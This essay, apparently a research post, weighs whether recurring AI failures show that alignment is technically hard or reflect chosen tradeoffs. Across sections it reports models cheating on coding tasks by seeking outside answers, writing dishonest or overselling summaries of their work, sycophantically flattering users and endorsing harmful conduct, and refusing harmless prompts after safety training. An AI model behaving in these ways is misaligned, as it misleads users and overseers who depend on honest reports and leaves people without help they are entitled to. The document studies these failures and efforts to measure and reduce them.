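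Cheating that earned a reward was already rare in coding. On one large family of tasks, it occurred in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's training attempts, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for the earlier Claude models that Anthropic tested. Yet Anthropic's detector flagged roughly a fifth of Mythos 5.1's attempts on the tasks it shared with other recent models, for trying to obtain answers from outside the task. Some of the flagged attempts may not have been wrong, and the figures leave out any cheating the detector missed. Still, models evidently keep trying to cheat even when they are hardly ever rewarded for it.

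The training-habit account explains cheating better than it explains overselling. An auditor can see that a login screen has no password. Auditing a grader that gave high marks to a polished research report with little substance is much harder, because the auditor has to recognize that the substance is missing.

### Forecasts for April 2027

Greenblatt expected much improvement. He gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. Both forecasts are about tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6, so improvement on the original tasks alone would not fulfil them. He also thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on the work that is hardest to check, where experts often disagree and judging an answer may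 be little easier than producing one.

By December 2026, the evidence fit both halves of this forecast. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Digital Applied, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. In training, reports that contradicted what the model had done fell from 0.59% of attempts for Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 on the same tasks. But the second measure counts only clear contradictions, and much of what Greenblatt complained about was misleading without being flatly false. In November, peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 still overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5.

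If overselling has almost disappeared by April 2027 and the models are no slower or less useful, developers will have needed some new knowledge to fix it, but less than a year's worth. That would be good evidence that this part of alignment is fairly easy. If it has disappeared only because developers accepted slower, more expensive or more hesitant models, the tradeoff explanation will be much more plausible than it is now. If overselling has changed little despite a serious effort, that would be the strongest evidence that the problem is technically difficult, though outsiders would need to know how serious the effort had been.

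Greenblatt mainly expects a mixed result, in which models report honestly on work that graders can check and oversell work that they can't. That would suggest that grading is the unsolved problem, and much of alignment research is very hard to grade. He expects AI companies to hand most of that research to models, possibly in a great hurry, and to have trouble noticing if the results only look good.

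## The price of avoiding a failure as a measure of difficulty

According to the tradeoff explanation, developers could have reduced fabrication or flattery by giving up something they wanted more. What they would have given up is an alignment tax, and people who call alignment hard sometimes mean that this tax is high. Anyone who explains a failure as a tradeoff therefore accepts that avoiding it carries an alignment tax, but still has to say how large the tax is.

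This objection doesn't apply at a dominated point, where the price is zero. It is strongest against premise 2, the claim that developers would have chosen much the same operating point whether alignment is easy or hard. If someone found a better way to tell forged bank warnings from real ones, the mail company could deliver the real ones it now loses without letting through many more forgeries, and it would probably do so. So its choice of threshold depends partly on how hard the technical problem is.

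### Paying the tax or reducing it

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes two responses to an alignment tax, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. One is to get developers to accept the tax, either by persuading them individually or by helping groups of them accept it together. The other is to reduce the tax, either by making existing methods easier to align or by speeding up work on methods that are already easy to align.

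If a failure recurs because of a tradeoff, people have so far neither reduced the tax enough nor accepted enough of it to avoid the failure. Reducing the tax takes research, so a tax that stays high despite serious effort is a sign of missing knowledge. The difficulty is practical when developers could bear the tax but are unwilling to.

In machine learning, the term usually refers only to a drop in a model's test scores after safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces this line of work to Amanda Askell and colleagues, who in 2021 studied whether aligned models were weaker than unaligned ones. A drop in scores doesn't measure money or time, but one can convert it into a delay. Suppose the best models gain 12 points a year on some test, and safety training lowers a new model's score by 4 points. Safety training has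 then put the developer about four months behind. On a test where scores rise by only 2 points a year, the same drop would put it two years behind.

### A tax that changes with capability

People describe alignment both as a problem that someone might solve and as a cost, or tax, that developers will have to keep paying. Both descriptions can be right, because the tax can change as the technology becomes more capable. A safety tax function gives, for each level of capability, the amount a developer must have spent on safety to keep the risk acceptable, as a share of what it has spent on capability. The table compares two invented problems.

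| Spent on capability | Safety spending needed for a one-off problem | Tax | Safety spending needed for an ongoing problem | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.1 billion | 10% | $0.1 billion | 10% |
| $10 billion | $4 billion | 40% | $1 billion | 10% |
| $100 billion | $4 billion | 4% | $10 billion | 10% |
| $1,000 billion | $4 billion | 0.4% | $100 billion | 10% |

The one-off problem needs a discovery that takes a lot of work to make but little work to apply afterwards. Error-correcting codes were such a discovery for noisy signals. The ongoing problem comes back in a new form at each level of capability, much as every new kind of software gives hackers something new to attack. Many real problems probably require a peak of work, then a little work permanently.

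A price measured today is a single point on the curve. The two problems in the table look identical at $1 billion, but at $10 billion the one-off problem looks four times as bad, even though it is far cheaper in the long run. A developer that always spent 10% would cope with the ongoing problem indefinitely but fail at the peak of the one-off problem, so the highest point of the curve can matter more than its average.

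The curve also depends on how much risk people will accept, since a stricter standard requires more spending at every level. The curves for different standards lie close together when a problem is well understood, because a little extra spending then buys a lot of safety, but they may lie far apart when it is poorly understood. In that case, a developer may also be unable to tell how much risk remains after its spending.

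Fabrication on short factual questions so far looks more like a one-off problem, because models can now avoid it while losing far fewer right answers than before. Cheating on long tasks looks more like an ongoing problem, because when Greenblatt closed one loophole, the model often used another.

### Two directions and an angle

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) defines the tax mathematically. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. Each list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and safety training moves that point. Whether this reduces the model's abilities depends on the direction of the move.

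- The safety direction is the one in which the point has to move for the model to become safer.
- The capability direction is the one that improves some ability, such as mathematics, fastest.
- The budget, B, is the furthest that training may move the point. It comes from a penalty that developers use to keep a model close to its original version, and has nothing to do with the money they set aside for safety.
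- The angle between the two directions is α.

ΔS is the resulting gain in safety and ΔC the change in capability. The most safety that a developer can get for a given change in capability is

ΔS = ΔC·cos α + sin α·√(B² − ΔC²)

This follows from splitting the move into a part along the capability direction, of length ΔC, and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the second part can be at most √(B² − ΔC²) long. Each part adds to safety according to how closely it points in the safety direction, which cos α and sin α measure.

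When B = 1 and α = 120°, safety and capability partly conflict. If the developer refuses to lose any capability, ΔC is 0 and the safety gain is sin 120°, or about 0.87. Raising that gain to its maximum of 1 requires giving up 0.5 of capability. Each further loss of capability also adds less safety. The first 0.25 given up adds about 0.10, and the next 0.25 adds only about 0.04.

A developer in this position might well make the safety improvements that involve no tradeoff and decline the rest. The failure would then keep recurring at a low rate, and people who saw only the recurrence would not know that most of the available safety could be gained without a tradeoff.

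At 60°, the safest point also has a safety gain of 1, but capability rises by 0.5 instead of falling. The table gives the results for five angles, again with B = 1.

| Angle | Most safety without losing capability | Change in capability at the safest point | Young's tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| 60° | 1 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 180° | 0 | −1 | 1 |

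The last column is misleading because, for a single capability, the tax rate measures how strongly safety and capability are coupled but not whether they conflict. Young defines the rate in this case as the square of cos α, and squaring removes the minus sign. The rate is therefore the same at 60° and 120°, even though the safest model is more capable at 60° and less capable at 120°.

The paper makes the same mistake about an angle of 0°. Young calls angles near 0° "the hard problem", in which any gain in safety means losing nearly as much capability. But at 0° the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so the model becomes safer as it becomes more capable. Safety and capability conflict at 180°, where ΔS = −ΔC. Young's description would make sense if moving along the safety direction made the model less safe, but in the formula that movement is a gain in safety. Elsewhere the paper allows for a "negative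 tax", in which improving a capability also improves safety.

The formula still shows how a tradeoff can range from severe to nonexistent. But it is theoretical and assumes that a model represents both safety and capability as straight-line directions. It describes average behaviour and small changes to a model, and Young expects the tax to be higher for a model that has to withstand deliberate attacks. It also takes the safety direction as given, but a developer can move a model a long way in a direction that only looks like safety, with little loss of capability. Something similar may have happened with the models that learned to resist a user who adds "right?" but still gave in when the user added "maybe?".

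### What researchers have measured

Some measured taxes are very large. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with an open model that other researchers had trained to reason at length, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions with safe replies. One version of the data gave a short, fixed line of thought before each refusal, while another gave long reasoning before each reply. They then tested the model on new harmful questions and on three sets of difficult mathematics and science problems.

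| Model | Harmful answers | Average score on the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| After reasoning training and short refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| After reasoning training and long safety reasoning | 30.8% | 56.3% |

Training on the short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but left the model worse at the problems than it had been before it learned to reason. Training on the longer replies harmed its problem-solving much less, but also prevented far fewer harmful answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff seemed unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety afterwards.

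The loss of capability may have been largely a product of the training method. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. Before safety training, the model gave harmful answers to 13.8% of the harmful requests in a standard test. An existing method, W-DOOR, and their own method both cut this to about 0.5%. But the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 74.8% to 37.2% with W-DOOR, while with their method it was 75.1%. Their method removes from each training step whatever would change how the model processes a sample of 1,000 ordinary tasks, so in Young's terms it moves the model only at right angles to its capabilities.

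W-DOOR did slightly better on another safety test, where 15.0% of requests got a harmful answer compared with 19.5%, so it wasn't worse on every measure. But few developers would give up half of a model's mathematics performance for that difference. The loss with any one method is therefore only an upper limit on the tax, because a better method may sacrifice less performance.

Both sides can use this result. The price was high with the older method because nobody had found a better one yet, which supports the objection to premise 2. But finding one seems to have taken ordinary research, which suggests that this problem was not very hard.

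Other attempts have been less successful. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, put Llama 3.1 8B through two stages of ordinary safety training, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 67.3% to 43.3%. With their method, which also removes the part of each training step that conflicts with general abilities, the score was 57.7%, which recovers about three-fifths of the loss.

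A model can also lose usefulness that the usual tests don't measure. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects a safety step only when it would push the model's reasoning in the wrong direction. This correction depends on the sign that Young's tax rate discards. On five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, the average score of a model with 7 billion weights barely changed, from 65.5% to 64.8%. A model nearly a hundred times as large fell from 86.6% to 85.3% on a test of general knowledge.

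By those measures, the tax is close to zero. But the researchers also gave the smaller model harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It refused 4.7% of them before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. Extra training against needless refusals reduced the figure only to 22.3%. Such refusals make the model less useful to people who ask innocent questions, even if it is as good at mathematics as before.

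Refusals are only part of this loss. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four safety-trained open models with versions modified to remove their tendency to refuse. A judge model read both answers to each harmless but sensitive-sounding prompt and chose the more helpful one. On the set of prompts closest to the line between harmless and harmful, refusals explained most of the loss. On the other two sets, they explained much less, and the safety-trained models often lost because their answers were less practical or less complete. The loss was also usually larger in other languages than in English, so measuring it only in English would underestimate it.

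Nearly all these studies are about refusing harmful requests, which is a small part of alignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of behavior in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with about 1% of the training text consisting of artificial documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. They then asked the models what an AI would do in thousands of scenarios involving deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and similar problems, each with one good and one bad option. The share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9% on the questions that had inspired the documents, and from 40% to 6% on questions from other sources.

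After the usual further training, models trained on the extra documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven tests of ability. That is a small loss for such a large improvement, and some of it may be chance, because training was too expensive for the researchers to repeat the runs. But choosing the good option in a two-option question is much easier than behaving well through hours of work on a computer.

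Researchers have measured what is lost by preventing fabrication, but none of these studies measures what would be lost by stopping a model from cheating on long tasks or overselling the results. For these failures, which are the hardest to explain as tradeoffs, estimates of the loss are still mostly guesswork.

### Whether the tax shrinks as models grow

Young divides the tax rate into a part that shrinks as models grow and a part that doesn't. The shrinking part comes from crowding. A model has to represent far more things than it has dimensions, so unrelated directions overlap slightly by chance. In a space of d dimensions, the average squared overlap between two random directions is 1/d. If 200 capabilities are unrelated to safety, they add about 200/d to the tax rate, which is 0.05 with 4,000 dimensions and about 0.01 with 16,000. This part stops shrinking if the number of capabilities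 grows as fast as the number of dimensions.

The permanent part of the tradeoff comes from the tasks themselves. Young's example is persuasive writing. To persuade readers honestly, a writer has to understand what they believe, anticipate their objections and choose words that will move them, and a manipulative writer needs the same skills. If that is right, making a model larger will never separate the ability to persuade from the ability to manipulate.

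This suggests a test in which researchers measure the tax on each task across a family of models of increasing size. If the tax keeps falling, larger models will make the problem easier without any new idea. If it levels off, developers face a lasting tradeoff and would have to change what they are training the model to do. The test should use actual losses of capability, because Young's squared rate would also level off where safety and capability permanently help each other.

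Sun, Zhang and colleagues report scores that allow a crude version of the test. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on safety data in two ways. One used example answers to imitate, and the other used pairs of answers with the better one marked. The table shows how many points each model lost on the instruction-following benchmark.

| Size of model | Loss with example answers | Loss with marked pairs |
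|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| 3 billion weights | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 7 billion weights | 7.0 | 1.1 |

With marked pairs, the loss shrinks as the models grow, but with example answers, the largest model loses the most. However, on a test of resisting harmful requests, the largest model's score rose from 44.8% to 90.5% with example answers but only to 63.6% with marked pairs, so part of its smaller loss with marked pairs reflects a smaller gain in safety. Three model sizes are also too few to show whether either trend levels off.

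*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes holding safety fixed and measuring the effort needed to reach it, which would be fairer. That effort may grow with capability at a different exponent for each kind of failure. For a model 100 times as capable, an exponent of 0.5 means ten times the effort, an exponent of 1 means 100 times, and an exponent of 1.5 means 1,000 times. An exponent of 1 corresponds to the ongoing problem with its constant 10% tax. The paper's pilot measurements use models of up to 72 billion weights and two-choice questions, which are very different from the leading models and the work people give them.

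The older evidence is mixed but somewhat encouraging. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites a finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback made small models less capable but improved models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights. *aiXamine* (2026), which compares open models of different sizes, found that safety scores rose steadily up to about 4 billion weights, but that a model's balance between safety and usefulness depended mainly on its later training. This partly supports premise 1, because developers control that training.

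### When the developer's choice depends on the price

The original calculation gave developers a 0.8 probability of picking an operating point with the failure, whether alignment was easy or hard. Suppose instead that the probability is 0.9 if alignment is hard, because avoiding the failure then has a higher price, and 0.5 if it is easy. The technical cause still produces the failure with probability 0.9 if alignment is hard and 0.3 if it is easy. (All these numbers are invented, as before.)

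- If alignment is hard, the probability of the failure is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.
- If alignment is easy, it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65.

The likelihood ratio increases from 1.14 to 0.99 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.52, and an undecided person's belief that alignment is hard rises to 60% instead of 53%. Some of the increase occurs because developers in the new example accept the failure less often on average. If they accepted it with probability 0.7 whether alignment was hard or easy, the ratio would be 1.23 and the belief 55%. The rest of the increase comes from letting their choice depend on difficulty. So a recurring failure can be moderate evidence that alignment is hard even when developers chose to accept it.

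A defender of the tradeoff explanation can grant all this and reply that people should look at the price itself. If a high price is evidence that alignment is hard, then a low or falling price is evidence that it is easy. To use the same numbers, suppose developers accept the failure whenever the price is high and try to avoid it whenever the price is low. The price is then high with probability 0.9 if alignment is hard and 0.5 if it is easy.

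| What an undecided person learns | Belief that alignment is hard |
|---|---|
| The failure recurred | 60% |
| The price is high | 64% |
| The price is high and the failure recurred | 64% |
| The price is low | 17% |
| The price is low and the failure recurred | 38% |

Once a person knows that the price is high, the recurrence gives them no further evidence about how hard alignment is, because the developer would have accepted the failure in any case. If the price is low, a recurrence means that the developer tried the fix and it did not fully work, which is more likely if alignment is hard. Even in that case, the person puts the probability that alignment is hard below 50%. On these assumptions, learning the price changes the person's estimate more than learning of the failure does.

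Developers now give up less to prevent fabrication on short questions, which is better evidence that this part of alignment is easy than the recurrence of fabrication is that it is hard. The best methods for getting models to refuse harmful requests now barely lower test scores, although needless refusals and thinner answers remain. Developers have no fix for overselling on work that nobody can grade reliably, so an alignment tax in the ordinary sense doesn't exist yet, and the lack of one is not evidence that the tax would be low.

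Researchers have also measured how much must be given up to avoid a failure only for an unrepresentative sample of failures. The measurement requires a way to detect the failure and a method that reduces it, and a failure that meets both conditions is probably easier to fix than one that doesn't. The average measured sacrifice could therefore fall every year, even if avoiding the failures that nobody can measure still requires giving up as much as before.

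## Commercial pressure and the choice of operating point: sycophancy

A developer can know an easy way to avoid a failure and still not use it. If companies under commercial pressure reliably choose operating points with too much of a failure, calling the failure "only a choice" is not very reassuring, because the same companies will also make choices about far more capable systems. Sycophancy is the natural test of this objection, since customers may enjoy being flattered.

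### Where a developer stops

Suppose a chatbot flatters people in half of the conversations where they ask for advice, and its developer knows five adjustments that would each remove a fifth of the flattery. Each adjustment makes the chatbot slightly less pleasant, so some customers leave. Each also saves the developer some money by reducing complaints, lawsuits and bad publicity. The rest of the benefit goes to other people, such as a user who keeps a good job that the chatbot would have encouraged him to quit, or his sister, who gets an apology he would not otherwise have made. The table gives invented figures in millions of dollars a year.

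| Conversations with flattery | Revenue the developer loses | What the developer saves | Harm that others avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 40% | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 40% → 30% | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 30% → 20% | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 20% → 10% | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 10% → 0% | 30 | 1 | 10 |

The developer makes the first two adjustments and stops at 30%, because the third would cost it $6 million and save it only $4 million. If we count everyone's gains and losses, the best point is 10%. Even then, removing the last of the flattery isn't worthwhile, because it costs $30 million for a total benefit of $11 million. The cost is presumably this high because the chatbot has become quarrelsome by this stage.

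The developer knows how to make all five adjustments, so technical difficulty doesn't affect where it stops. Neither does the harm spared to other people, shown in the last column. If each adjustment spared them $10 billion of harm instead of $10 million, the developer would still stop at 30%, as long as none of that harm affected the developer itself.

A company can end up at such an operating point just by repeatedly releasing whichever version its customers come back to most, without calculating anything.

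### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such release. In April 2025 the company was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

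The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. It also did well in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's subjective doubts justified holding back a version that users liked, and it chose to release it. A week later it said this was "the wrong call".

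The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

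On this account, premise 1 of the tradeoff argument is only partly true. OpenAI chose to release the model, but without a test it couldn't know how much sycophancy it was accepting. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe a more deliberate decision. They and their colleagues at the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Four said that users of the new version, which staff called HH, were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a discussion channel about its sycophancy. OpenAI says that hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, the user figures outweighed the testers' doubts, but the accounts differ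 on how clear the warning was.

OpenAI's choice of which version to restore fits a tradeoff explanation better than the release itself does. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version, GG, was also sycophantic, but OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI knowingly accepted some flattery to keep those improvements. But it was choosing among existing versions, and perhaps none of them combined better coding with less flattery. In August, it released GPT-5, a less validating model.

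The rollback only restored an older model that was sycophantic to a lesser degree, so its speed doesn't show that OpenAI had a fix available, either. Experts told Fortune (2025) at the time that there was no easy fix, and that fully dealing with sycophancy would take substantial changes to how developers train models.

### What people prefer

OpenAI's users were typical in liking flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, and then tested how people respond to such endorsement.

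Its best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, a figure that is easy to misread. The researchers collected 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. A 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues gives the underlying rates. Among answers that took a clear position, people endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time and the models 87% of the time on average, a gap of 48 percentage points. The models therefore endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did.

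A second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases and the human readers never did, a gap of 51 points. The published 49% is apparently the average of the gaps on the two sets, so it means percentage points. Reading it as an ordinary percentage greatly understates the difference on advice.

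However, both comparisons have weaknesses that exaggerate the difference between models and people. The human rate is 0% because the researchers used only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On the advice questions, the researchers left out answers that took no clear position, which were most of the answers from people and models alike. Among all answers, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user 39% of the time, compared with 12% for people, and two of the smaller models did so about as rarely as people.

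The researchers also gave the models thousands of statements describing harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature. When they took a position, the models endorsed 47% of these statements on average. Claude Sonnet 3.7 endorsed 29% and GPT-4o endorsed 67%. The two models competed for many of the same customers, so a difference this large suggests that at least one developer knew how to reduce sycophancy. The study used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was released well before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

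The researchers tested how people respond in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that did one or the other, over eight rounds of conversation. Those who got the supportive model rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it 8% to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends.

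According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants did not notice the sycophancy and thought the supportive and critical models were equally objective. In one example, a user has pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he is unemployed, and the model replies that his actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship. The model never says he was right, but he could easily take its reply to mean that.

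These results show a commercial reason for sycophancy, though less exactly than the study's conclusions suggest. The critical model had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, and the study had no neutral model for comparison. People may prefer flattery to condemnation but prefer tactful honesty to both. The study also recorded only whether participants said they would come back. OpenAI's A/B test partly addresses these problems, because it recorded what users did and compared HH with other versions of an ordinary product. Together, the study and the test make it fairly likely that a developer that cut sycophancy would lose some customers, but neither shows how many.

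### Sycophancy that developers inherit

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that much of the models' sycophancy is already there before developers train on anyone's preferences. This suggests that sycophancy doesn't come entirely from chasing users' approval, so developers may not be able to get rid of it by changing what they reward. The study followed 30 open models through 741 saved stages of training. At each stage, the researchers supplied the model's first verdict on a moral question, had a user disagree, and measured how much more often the model changed its verdict than it did after a neutral remark.

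In most of the models, this tendency appeared before the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra rate of changed verdicts rose from 24 to 59 percentage points soon after its developers added text containing instructions to the training mix. Later training moved the rate by a median of 11 points, upward in some models and downward in others. It rose in one assistant built from the OLMo base and fell in another.

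A developer starts with a model that already tends to give way to users, and later training can weaken or strengthen that tendency, so commercial pressure doesn't create sycophancy from nothing. This makes neglect a more plausible explanation than it first appears, because a company that never worked on sycophancy would probably still release a somewhat sycophantic model.

### Warmth and pushback at Anthropic

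Anthropic has tested its models for sycophancy since 2022 and has described a tradeoff in them. In December 2025 it reported a stress test in which its newer models took over real conversations that older ones had begun. The new model reads the earlier replies as its own, and changing course is difficult because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said. The rate of appropriate course correction was 10% for Claude Opus 4.5, 16.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

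These are success rates, so Haiku did best, though some summaries have reported them as failure rates. The remaining 63% to 90% may not all have been sycophantic, because Anthropic used a broad set of old conversations without selecting those that had gone wrong, and some may have needed little correction.

Anthropic attributes the differences to a tradeoff between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back, found in testing that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. This is close to a direct admission of premise 1, because the company knew how to get more pushback and chose less. The choice may also have been right, since a model that objects to sensible plans gives bad advice, whether or not it loses customers.

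Results were much more favourable in another of Anthropic's tests, in which one Claude model plays a user in a troubling situation over dozens of exchanges and a second grades the tested model's replies. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 all scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. Taken together, the two tests most likely mean that the frontier moved outward between generations and that Anthropic then picked a warmer point on it for Opus 4.5 than for Haiku 4.5.

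Anthropic later worked on sycophancy in conversations about relationships, where it was doing the most damage. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when people argued with it, and they argued more often about relationships than about other subjects.

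Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships using the kinds of argument that had made Claude give in. The model being trained answered each one twice, and another copy of Claude graded the answers against Anthropic's written principles. In a new stress test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused this, because much else changed between the two models.

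Opus 4.7 may have moved along the frontier, giving up some warmth for candour, or it may have pushed the frontier outward. The halved rate is compatible with either, because Anthropic published no figures on how warm people found the new model or how often they returned to it. One of Anthropic's examples looks like an outward move. A user asked whether some text messages sounded anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts elsewhere in the conversation. That answer is more accurate than a plain yes or no without being any colder.

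But a company chooses its own examples, and the stress test used only conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. A model that disagreed with everybody would do very well on it. A fairer test would also include conversations in which the user is right and count the model's needless objections. If sycophancy halved while needless objections and return visits stayed the same, the frontier moved outward. If return visits fell instead, Anthropic gave up some revenue for honesty, which would be evidence against the idea that companies never do.

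### Better technology or a bigger budget

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, by Buck Shlegeris, gives a general account of such decisions. A developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety, an amount Shlegeris calls its "safety budget". Someone who wants more safety can improve the technology or increase the budget. Christiano similarly distinguishes reducing the alignment tax from getting developers to accept it.

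Shlegeris describes two kinds of developer. A "rushed reasonable developer" has the same values and beliefs as the person who wants safety, but is short of time, perhaps because a rival is a year behind and it would be disastrous if the rival caught up. In the other case, which he calls "limited political will", the developer cares much less about the risk, but people who do care have some power over the developer, for example because they work there and can threaten to leave.

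Both the reasonable developer and the reluctant one can trade efficiently, which means getting the most safety for whatever usefulness they lose. The reasonable developer does this because it wants the safety. If the people pressing for safety can choose the measures, up to some total loss of usefulness, the reluctant developer will trade efficiently too, because they will pick the measures that add the most safety.

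The budget model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or badly informed staff. The developer then tries to satisfy those people, which may do little for safety. Shlegeris thinks such cases may well matter more than the ones the model fits. He advises judging each proposal by how much safety it would bring and how likely a company is to agree to it, and being wary of thinking in terms of a general budget.

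In April 2025, the sycophancy that most angered ChatGPT users was its absurd compliments. One user asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. If a company removed the gushing language but kept the endorsements, the complaints might well stop while most of the harm continued. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a neutral, machine-like endorsement made people just as sure of themselves as a warm one.

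### What customers punish

An obvious objection is that markets punish failures too. Mockery from users led OpenAI to withdraw HH within days. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had strong reasons to change course, and GPT-5 did push back more against delusions.

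Some customers then complained that GPT-5, the safer model, was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, so ChatGPT could be a friend again. Customers can now choose ChatGPT's personality.

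This roughly matches the invented table. Public anger increases how much a developer saves by reducing flattery, so the developer makes another adjustment or two, until the next one would lose more customers than it would placate.

Greenblatt considers the same reply in Redwood Research's essay on overselling and cheating. He expects companies to fix fairly quickly the versions of these problems that are easy to notice and measure. He is somewhat sceptical that commercial incentives alone will fix the rest, and overall he thinks they "don't solve the problem but might help a bunch". Companies do have one strong incentive beyond pleasing customers. They want models to do AI research for them, and a model that exaggerates its results is bad at research.

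Greenblatt focuses on how companies deal with that. They could collect good training data for the tasks that make models more capable, many of which are fairly easy to check, or they could organise their research around easily measured metrics. Either approach might be enough for a company's own purposes but leave models as unreliable as before on safety research. General methods that taught a model to be honest about everything would help much more, provided the model wasn't already scheming. He also thinks it plausible that companies will mishandle the problem even by their own commercial standards.

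Sycophancy shows that work can be hard to check even when a customer reads every word of it. A programmer whose software crashes knows something went wrong, but someone who takes a chatbot's side of a family quarrel may never find out that a franker adviser would have told her to apologise, and she is likely to rate the conversation highly. Market pressure depends on what customers notice, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments mostly did not notice the sycophancy.

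### Later and larger choices

The evidence on sycophancy is much more informative about the practical difficulty of alignment than about its technical difficulty. Developers have several ways to reduce sycophancy, including targeted training. The Stanford researchers found that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" also makes it more critical. Nobody has shown how to remove sycophancy completely without making models disagreeable, but OpenAI could have avoided what happened in April 2025 without solving that problem, because it had a warning and an older version it could have kept.

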